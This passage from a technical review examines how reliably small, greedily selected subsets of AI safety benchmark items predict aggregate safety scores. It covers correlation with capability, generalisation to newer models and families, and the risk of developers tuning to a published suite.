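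Gringras also estimated how reliably an average over four safety benchmarks distinguishes models. The reliability was 0.251 on a scale from 0 to 1, with a 95% interval from 0.000 to 0.879. The interval is wide mainly because the study had only six models. Gringras concludes that the data do not support using a single composite score for release decisions.

### Overlap with general capability

Some safety benchmarks mostly measure how capable a model is. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) is named after the practice of presenting gains in capability as progress in safety. Ren and colleagues gave each of 26 chat models a capability score, the first principal component of its results on 12 capability benchmarks. They then calculated the rank correlation across models between this score and various safety scores, all oriented so that higher means safer.

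| Safety benchmark | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|
| ETHICS (moral knowledge) | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench (human preferences) | 0.79 |
| BBQ, ambiguous questions (bias) | −0.37 |
| MACHIAVELLI (harmful behaviour in text games) | −0.50 |
| Sycophancy | −0.67 |

These figures describe models from 2024 and earlier, and later studies have had mixed results. *PropensityBench* (2025), which tests how inclined agents are to take dangerous actions, found a correlation of only about 0.10 between safety and ratings on the LMArena chat leaderboard.

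In the agent audit by Wang and colleagues, the correlation between capability and safety varied with both the models and the metric. Capability correlated at −0.44 with avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios among 21 models, but at −0.16 when the sample grew to 40. Its correlation with resistance to jailbreaks rose from 0.08 among 21 models to 0.34 among 41. Neither change was large enough to rule out chance.

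On R-Judge, MMLU scores had a correlation of 0.71 with balanced accuracy, which counts harmful and harmless records equally, but only 0.16 with the share of harmless records that a model labelled correctly. On F1, the benchmark's headline metric, a model that labels every record unsafe scores 0.690, higher than five of the 21 models with valid results. Greedy selection can't correct a poor metric, so the tester should choose the metric before selecting items.

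*XL-SafetyBench* (2026) tested ten models in ten languages. Across the 100 model-language pairs, MMLU scores had a correlation of −0.47 with the success rate of attacks, so higher scores went with greater safety. After subtracting each model's and each language's average, the correlation was −0.03, which suggests that language ability alone doesn't explain why a model is less safe in some languages. Capability could still help predict which models are safer overall, because the adjustment removes the average differences between models.

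Developers usually have capability scores already, so a tester can include them as predictors before choosing any safety items. If a safety aggregate has a correlation of 0.8 with capability, the capability score explains 64% of the aggregate's variance. As with mandatory items, greedy selection then starts with these predictors and picks the safety items that best explain the remaining 36%.

A capability score may improve the prediction even when it is uncorrelated with the target. For example, it could help separate models that refuse AgentHarm's tasks from models that fail at them. It would then be a suppressor, like the harmless chemistry question in the earlier example, and greedy selection could leave it out unless it is included from the start.

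### Which aggregates a few items can predict

*Item Response Theory for AI Safety* tested how well 25 adaptively chosen items recover the ranking of held-out models on seven combined scores. The table shows the result for each score alongside the average correlation between the benchmarks in it.

| Combined score | Average correlation | Rank correlation from 25 items |
|---|---|---|
| HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and reversed OR-Bench-Hard | 0.78 | 0.96 |
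| AdvBench and Health-ORSC | 0.58 | 0.91 |
| Five harm benchmarks | 0.57 | 0.92 |
| Do-Not-Answer and TruthfulQA | 0.52 | 0.85 |
| All eight benchmarks | 0.10 | 0.79 |
| Health-ORSC, OR-Bench-Hard and TruthfulQA | −0.16 | 0.69 |
| HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and OR-Bench-Hard | −0.18 | 0.79 |

A few items can predict an average well when models that score high on one of its benchmarks tend to score high on the others. When benchmarks are negatively correlated, much of the shared variation cancels, and the average depends on smaller differences that are harder to measure. Reversing the OR-Bench-Hard scores improved predictions of the eight-benchmark score. With 25 random items, the rank correlation rose from 0.65 to 0.82, a larger gain than any tested selection method achieved over random choice.

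Ease of prediction is a poor reason for choosing an aggregate, although the paper calls an average with conflicting directions incoherent. With OR-Bench-Hard reversed, a model that refuses every request gets the highest possible score. The reversed aggregate measures strictness well, but a developer who wants a model to refuse harmful requests and answer harmless ones needs the original direction, even though that score is harder to predict.

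### How the weights change γ

The weights used to compute the overall safety score affect b, the items' correlations with that score, but not C, the items' correlations with each other. The submodularity ratio γ depends on both b and C, so a tester can change the guarantee by changing the weights, without changing any item.

The three refusal benchmarks illustrate this. HarmBench and SORRY-Bench have a correlation of 0.89, and their correlations with OR-Bench-Hard average about −0.72. Treating each benchmark as one item and using −0.72 for both pairs that include OR-Bench-Hard gives the following initial ratios for HarmBench and OR-Bench-Hard under three sets of weights.

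| Weights (HarmBench, SORRY-Bench, OR-Bench-Hard) | b for HarmBench | b for OR-Bench-Hard | Sum of separate R² | Joint R² | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 0.85 | −0.32 | 0.82 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| ½, ½, 1 | 0.32 | 0.39 | 0.26 | 0.90 | 0.28 |
| 1, 1, −1 | 0.94 | −0.88 | 1.67 | 0.97 | 1.71 |

When the three benchmarks have equal weights, harmful requests count for two thirds of the aggregate because two of the benchmarks test them. OR-Bench-Hard therefore correlates negatively with the aggregate. The second row gives harmful and harmless requests equal weight. The pair explains as much of the aggregate as before, but each benchmark alone explains little, so the ratio falls from 0.92 to 0.28. Since γ can't exceed the ratio for any pair, the guarantee for two picks is at most about 26% of the optimum. Greedy selection still finds the best pair among these three benchmarks, but a larger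 pool could contain a distracting item like the one in the earlier refusal example.

A tester should therefore choose the weights on safety grounds, then calculate b and check how greedy selection behaves. Adding another refusal benchmark changes the weights, so the tester should repeat the check whenever the suite changes.

### When to predict a profile

A safety profile is a better target than an aggregate score when the parts of the aggregate conflict or are largely unrelated. When they conflict, as refusal and over-refusal do, separate targets can also make greedy selection easier, as in the earlier refusal example.

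When safety scores are unrelated, fewer benchmarks can be left out. Given the correlations that Wang and colleagues found between R-Judge, InjecAgent and AgentHarm, the best linear prediction of any one benchmark's score from the other two explains at most 20% of its variance. R-Judge and AgentHarm together explain 73% of the variance in the average of all three standardized scores, but largely because they make up two thirds of that average.

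A tester who needs all three results should therefore run all three benchmarks and look for redundant items within each. When benchmarks agree closely, as HarmBench and SORRY-Bench do, it makes more sense to pool their items and select greedily from the pool, provided the benchmarks also agree under a second judge.

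## Whether a selection holds for new models

The guarantees for R² depend on correlations estimated from models already tested, so they do not bound the prediction error for a new model. The estimates may be wrong, or the new model may behave differently from the earlier ones.

### A perfect fit from random numbers

In a table of M models, the standardized columns each sum to zero, so they lie in a space with M − 1 dimensions, and any M − 1 linearly independent items span it. The standardized aggregate score lies in the same space, so some weighted sum of those items reproduces it exactly, with an R² of 1. This is true whatever the items measure, so columns of random numbers would fit the aggregate as well as real safety tests do. With M − 1 such items, greedy selection reaches 100% of the optimum, but that is no evidence that the selected items will predict a new model's score.

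Smaller sets can mislead in the same way. Suppose k items are unrelated to the target and all scores are normally distributed. The items' R² on the table still averages k/(M − 1), which is 0.50 for k = 14 items and M = 29 models. On new models, the squared errors of the same regression average (M − 2)/(M − k − 2) times those from guessing the mean. Here that ratio is 27/13, or about 2.1, so the R² on new models is about −1.1.

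Searching a large pool adds to the problem, because greedy selection picks items for their high correlations with the target, and some correlations are high by chance. The best of 400 unrelated items typically explains about 31% of the target's variance in a score table with 29 models, and about 12% in one with 77.

### Estimated and actual R²

Smola compared the R² that five benchmarks reached on held-out models with the R² they would reach if the estimated correlations were exact. The table shows the average of each for greedy selection by explained variance.

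| Score matrix | Models | Share of scores available | Estimated R² | R² on held-out models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 5,452 | 100% | 0.921 | 0.920 |
| MTEB | 263 | 77% | 0.849 | 0.790 |
| MERGED | 118 | 31% | 0.709 | 0.593 |
| BenchPress | 83 | 34% | 0.756 | −0.085 |

On BenchPress, a tester would expect to explain three quarters of the variance but would do worse than guessing the average.

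The gaps on MERGED and BenchPress have different causes. On MERGED, 0.103 of the 0.116 gap exists because many held-out models have no score on some of the selected benchmarks. A tester who runs every selected benchmark on a new model would avoid this part of the gap. On BenchPress, missing scores account for only 0.185 of the 0.842 gap, and most of the rest comes from wrong correlations.

Sparse tables make correlations hard to estimate because few models have scores on both benchmarks of a pair. If a random third of BenchPress's scores were available, a typical pair would share nine or ten models. With nine models and an estimated correlation of 0.5, the 95% interval runs from about −0.25 to 0.87. MERGED is just as sparse, but it combines whole leaderboards, and benchmarks from the same leaderboard usually share many models. That probably explains why its correlations are more useful.

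Predictions for held-out models improved somewhat when Smola computed each BenchPress correlation only from the models that had both scores. Selection by explained variance reached an R² of 0.301, but random selection also improved, from 0.120 to 0.230. The differences between them are too uncertain to show that selecting by explained variance helped.

Smola also repeated the tests with only a tenth of the models for training. The table gives the R² for five benchmarks chosen by facility location, with random choice for comparison.

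| Score matrix | Training models after the cut | Before the cut | After the cut | Random, after the cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | about 545 | 0.919 | 0.918 | 0.891 |
| Open LLM Leaderboard v2 | about 450 | 0.736 | 0.735 | 0.636 |
| MTEB | about 26 | 0.767 | 0.642 | 0.625 |
| MERGED | about 12 | 0.614 | 0.137 | 0.142 |

The number of remaining models matters more than the share removed. Several hundred models gave the same accuracy as several thousand, but with a few dozen or fewer, selection no longer clearly beat random choice.

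Safety tables are closer to the small end, with 29 to 82 models in those of Spagliardi and colleagues. HELM Lite, a capability table with few missing scores, has only slightly more, about 90. On HELM Lite, facility location reached 0.719 and random choice 0.669, with a 95% interval for the difference from −0.063 to 0.163.

### Models released later

A random split puts models of the same generation in both the training and test sets, but a tester needs predictions for the next generation. Smola therefore selected five benchmarks using only models that appeared before a cutoff date, then predicted the scores of later models. The last column gives the R² for facility location on random splits of the same size.

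| Score matrix and cutoff | Old / new models | Facility location | Explained variance | Random | Facility location, random splits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELM Lite, first release | 30 / 61 | 0.718 | 0.581 | 0.382 | 0.694 |
| MTEB, March 2026 | 263 / 57 | 0.734 | 0.727 | 0.647 | 0.784 |
| Open LLM Leaderboard v2, January 2025 | 2,593 / 1,888 | 0.736 | 0.723 | 0.655 | 0.698 |
| Epoch AI, January 2025 | 119 / 158 | 0.635 | 0.682 | 0.511 | 0.409 |
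| Epoch AI, January 2026 | 194 / 83 | 0.441 | 0.719 | 0.410 | 0.408 |

Selection beat random choice in every row, and later models often look easier to predict than a random sample of models. Part of that apparent ease is an artefact of how R² treats a general rise in scores. Suppose old models average 50 points and new ones average 70 with a standard deviation of 5. A method that predicts 70 for every new model has an R² of 0.94 relative to a baseline that always predicts 50, although it doesn't distinguish between the new models.

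Computing R² against the new models' own average removes this effect. Facility location's R² on HELM Lite then falls from 0.718 to 0.371, compared with about 0.68 on random splits. On the Epoch data with the January 2025 cutoff, it falls from 0.635 to −0.963, and no method stays above zero. So a suite can show that a new generation is safer overall and still be useless for choosing between two models from that generation.

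These results come from one split per cutoff, and each method's R² covers only the new models with a score on at least one of the evaluations the method selected. With the July 2024 cutoff on the Epoch data, that was 65 models for facility location and 12 for explained variance, so the two R² values aren't directly comparable.

Zeng and Papailiopoulos ran a similar test with 27 newly released models. They predicted each model's scores from five known ones, using a table that contained only earlier models. The median error was 4.83 points, close to the 4.6 points they found when they hid scores at random. The low error is encouraging, but a median can stay low even if a method predicts a few models badly.

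### New model families

Models from the same developer often share training data and methods, so a random split can also put closely related models in both the training and test sets. Smola held out each model family in turn. With five benchmarks chosen by facility location, this lowered the average R², relative to ordinary cross-validation, by 0.020 on MMLU, 0.147 on MTEB and 0.337 on HELM Lite. On HELM Lite, choosing benchmarks at random gave a higher R² (0.471) than facility location (0.382).

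On MTEB, R² ranged from 0.318 for models from Jina AI to 0.868 for those from Minish Lab. The choice of benchmarks was not the main cause, since removing a model family barely changed which ones were selected. Some families have a different pattern of strengths, and no selection based on other families can account for it. A safety tester faces the same risk when a developer adopts a new training method that changes how its models refuse.

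### When new models outperform old ones

*How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark* (Zhang, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) compares 11 ways of predicting a model's full score from 50 items. The methods include clustering items, item response theory, searching over random subsets, and the lasso, which has the same aim as forward regression. Forward regression itself wasn't tested. The comparison used 19 benchmarks, each with results for at least 84 models, and repeated every test 100 times.

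One set of tests split the models at random and used three quarters of them for training. Another used the worst-scoring half of the models to predict the scores of the best-scoring 30%, which resembles testing a model that improves on all its predecessors. The table gives the average error, in points, for some of the methods.

| Method | Random split | Better new models |
|---|---|---|
| Random items, plain average | 4.8 | 4.6 |
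| Random items, ridge regression | 2.9 | 13.6 |
| Best of 10,000 random sets, ridge regression | 2.7 | 12.8 |
| Lasso | 3.6 | 16.6 |
| IRT combined with clustering | 3.3 | 4.7 |
| AIPW | 3.3 | 4.0 |

On random splits, even without selecting items, replacing the plain average with ridge regression (which penalises large weights) reduced the error by an average of 37% across benchmarks. Keeping the best of 10,000 random sets increased the reduction to only 42%. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the regression matters much more than the choice of items.

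In their averaged results, ridge regression with 50 items had an error of 2.9 points, while a plain average over 100 random items had an error of 3.3. For 50 items, then, the results don't support their claim that a plain average over random items beats every other method if it gets twice as many items.

The ranking reverses when the new models are better. Ridge regression's error rises to 13.6 points, three times that of the plain average. With 200 items, its error is still 11.1 points, compared with 2.0 for the plain average. The regression fits the relation between a few items and the total among weak models, and that relation doesn't hold for strong ones.

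AIPW (augmented inverse propensity weighting) is more robust. For each new model, it fits a regression that predicts the model's result on an item from the earlier models' results on that item. It then uses these predictions to correct for a sample that happens to be unusually easy or hard. With N items in total and n tested, the estimate is

average on tested items + (1 − n/N) × (average prediction on untested items − average prediction on tested items)

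Suppose a model passes 80% of 50 random items from a benchmark of 1,000. If predictions from earlier models average 0.78 on the tested items and 0.72 on the rest, the sample was easier than the rest of the benchmark, and the estimate falls to 0.80 − 0.95 × 0.06 = 0.743. If the earlier models' results don't help predict the new model's, the predictions hardly vary between items and the estimate stays near the plain average of 0.80.

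When new models were better, AIPW had a lower error than the plain average on 18 of the 19 benchmarks, though the reduction averaged only 13%. AIPW relies on a random sample of items. Greedy selection lacks this protection, so the average over the chosen items can differ systematically from the full score.

Bowyer, Locatelli and Cao (2026), in *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression*, dispute the claim that choosing items matters little. They use a greedy method called mRMR (minimum redundancy, maximum relevance). At each step, it adds the item with the highest ratio of information about the full score to average information shared with the items already chosen. They then predict the full score with a regression that uses pairs of items as well as individual items.

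On pass-or-fail benchmarks with 30 or 50 training models, this method predicted held-out models' scores better than random items or a search over random sets. It did less well with 15 training models, and its lead narrowed when whole model families were held out. When the new models were stronger than the training models, the AIPW approach was best, as Zhang and colleagues had found. In both studies, then, a selected set worked best for models similar to those used to select it.

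Bowyer and colleagues also found that their predictions tend to be too low for the best models and too high for the worst. Overestimating the worst models is the more dangerous error in a safety evaluation, because an unusually unsafe model would look safer than it is. They advise against using a selected set for models much better or worse than the training models, because such models may pass or fail every item in the set.

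### Sparse and unpaired responses

Most of these methods require earlier models to have answered the same items, but in public data they often haven't. Helm, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) examined Every Eval Ever, a shared collection of evaluation results, in *Benchmark Prediction with Sparse and Unpaired Cached Responses*. Only 15% of the collection's possible model-benchmark pairs have results, and 59% of model pairs have no benchmark in common.

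Their method, like the one in the earlier jailbreak study of 79 models, places models on a map according to their responses. It can compare models that answered similar prompts instead of identical ones, and it predicts a model's score from the five models nearest to it on the map. In every test, they excluded all other models made by the target model's developer.

On 18 HELM tasks, with one prompt per task, the method's average error was 0.137, compared with 0.292 for the plain score on that prompt. With eight prompts per task, the plain score had the lower error (0.092 against 0.109), and a weighted combination of the two had an error of 0.073. The method's advantage is again largest when the tester has very few responses.

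This could let a tester learn from models that answered different safety prompts, though it doesn't determine which prompts to run next. Helm and colleagues also created the gaps in their experiments by deleting results at random from complete tables, and they acknowledge that real gaps depend on the developer, the release date and how well a model is likely to do. If developers mostly publish safety scores that look good, the available scores will vary less than the true ones, which will distort the estimated correlations.

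### Tuning to a published suite

Even an accurate selection can stop predicting the full score once developers optimise for it. Suppose a model passes 800 of 1,000 safety prompts, including 20 of the 25 in a published small suite. The developer trains the model to pass the five prompts it failed in the small suite, and its results on all other prompts stay the same. The small suite's average rises from 0.80 to 1.00, while the full score rises from 0.800 to 0.805.

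This can happen without any training on the prompts. If 20 checkpoints each have a true pass rate of 0.80 and their failures are independent, the best of them will typically pass 23 of the 25 items, or 92%. A developer who ships the checkpoint with the highest score will therefore overestimate its safety. The effect is smaller if the checkpoints fail on the same items.

shash42, in *What does your benchmark actually measure?*, argues that developers and models eventually find the simplest way to raise a benchmark's score, which is often not the ability that the benchmark's name suggests. Smola also warns that a narrow selection could encourage overfitting. But these are arguments, and no published study appears to have measured how quickly a small safety suite loses accuracy after publication.

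The closest experiment is Smola's simulation of leaked questions, which raised some models' scores on one benchmark. When 30% of the models gained a fifth of the score range, selection by explained variance or facility location never included that benchmark in the first five picks. Selection by entropy did so in 90% of the trials on MTEB, because the inflated scores were harder to predict. The simulation covers leaks before the selection, so it doesn't show what happens when developers tune to the chosen items afterwards.

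Keeping the prompts secret is the most direct remedy, but it is hard when the developer runs the suite on its own checkpoints. An outside tester or a separate team within the company would have to hold the prompts.

Another option is to rotate the items, which may reduce accuracy only slightly. Smola repeatedly removed a fifth of the training models from MERGED and selected five benchmarks again. Two of the resulting sets typically shared only about one benchmark, yet they predicted as well as the original selection. A tester with such a table could keep several good sets, fit a separate regression for each, and switch between them. On MMLU, by contrast, the selection hardly changed, so the tester would have to exclude earlier picks to get a new set.

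Smola recommends periodic full evaluations, which show whether the predictions still hold. A developer could run 50 items on each of 20 checkpoints and all 1,000 on the final one, which takes 2,000 responses instead of 20,000. A smaller check is to add 100 random items from outside the suite. If the true pass rate is 0.80, their average has a standard error of 0.04, which is small enough to show that a predicted score of 1.00 is wrong.

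### Checks before use

A tester should first measure the error on held-out models, repeating the whole selection within each split. If the held-out models influence the choice of items, the measured error will be too small. The training set should also exclude fine-tuned versions and checkpoints of any held-out model.

Splitting the models by release date shows whether a selection made on older models works for newer ones. The tester should measure R² against the new models' own average and check the errors separately for the safest and least safe models. Selecting items on the safer models and predicting the scores of the less safe ones is also worth trying, because Zhang and colleagues tested only the opposite direction.

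Greedy selection should be compared with many random sets of the same size, using the same regression method, and with the plain average over random items. If greedy selection has no clear advantage, a random sample is the better choice because its plain average is an unbiased estimate of the overall score even for an unusual model.

Comparisons with that baseline need an uncertainty interval that accounts for the overlap between training sets. With 50 splits that each hold out a tenth of the models, Smola's corrected interval is 2.6 times as wide as one that treats the splits as independent.

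The predicted score also needs an interval. Zeng and Papailiopoulos use conformal prediction, which sets the interval's width from errors on scores that the method has not seen. In the simplest version, a tester sorts the errors on 19 held-out models by size and uses the 18th smallest as the margin on each side. The interval then has at least a 90% chance of containing the actual score if the new model is like the held-out ones, so errors from the split by release date are more realistic to use than those from a random split. If the predicted safety score is 0.93 and the margin is 0.05, the small suite can't establish that the model meets a threshold of 0.9, and the tester should run the full evaluation.
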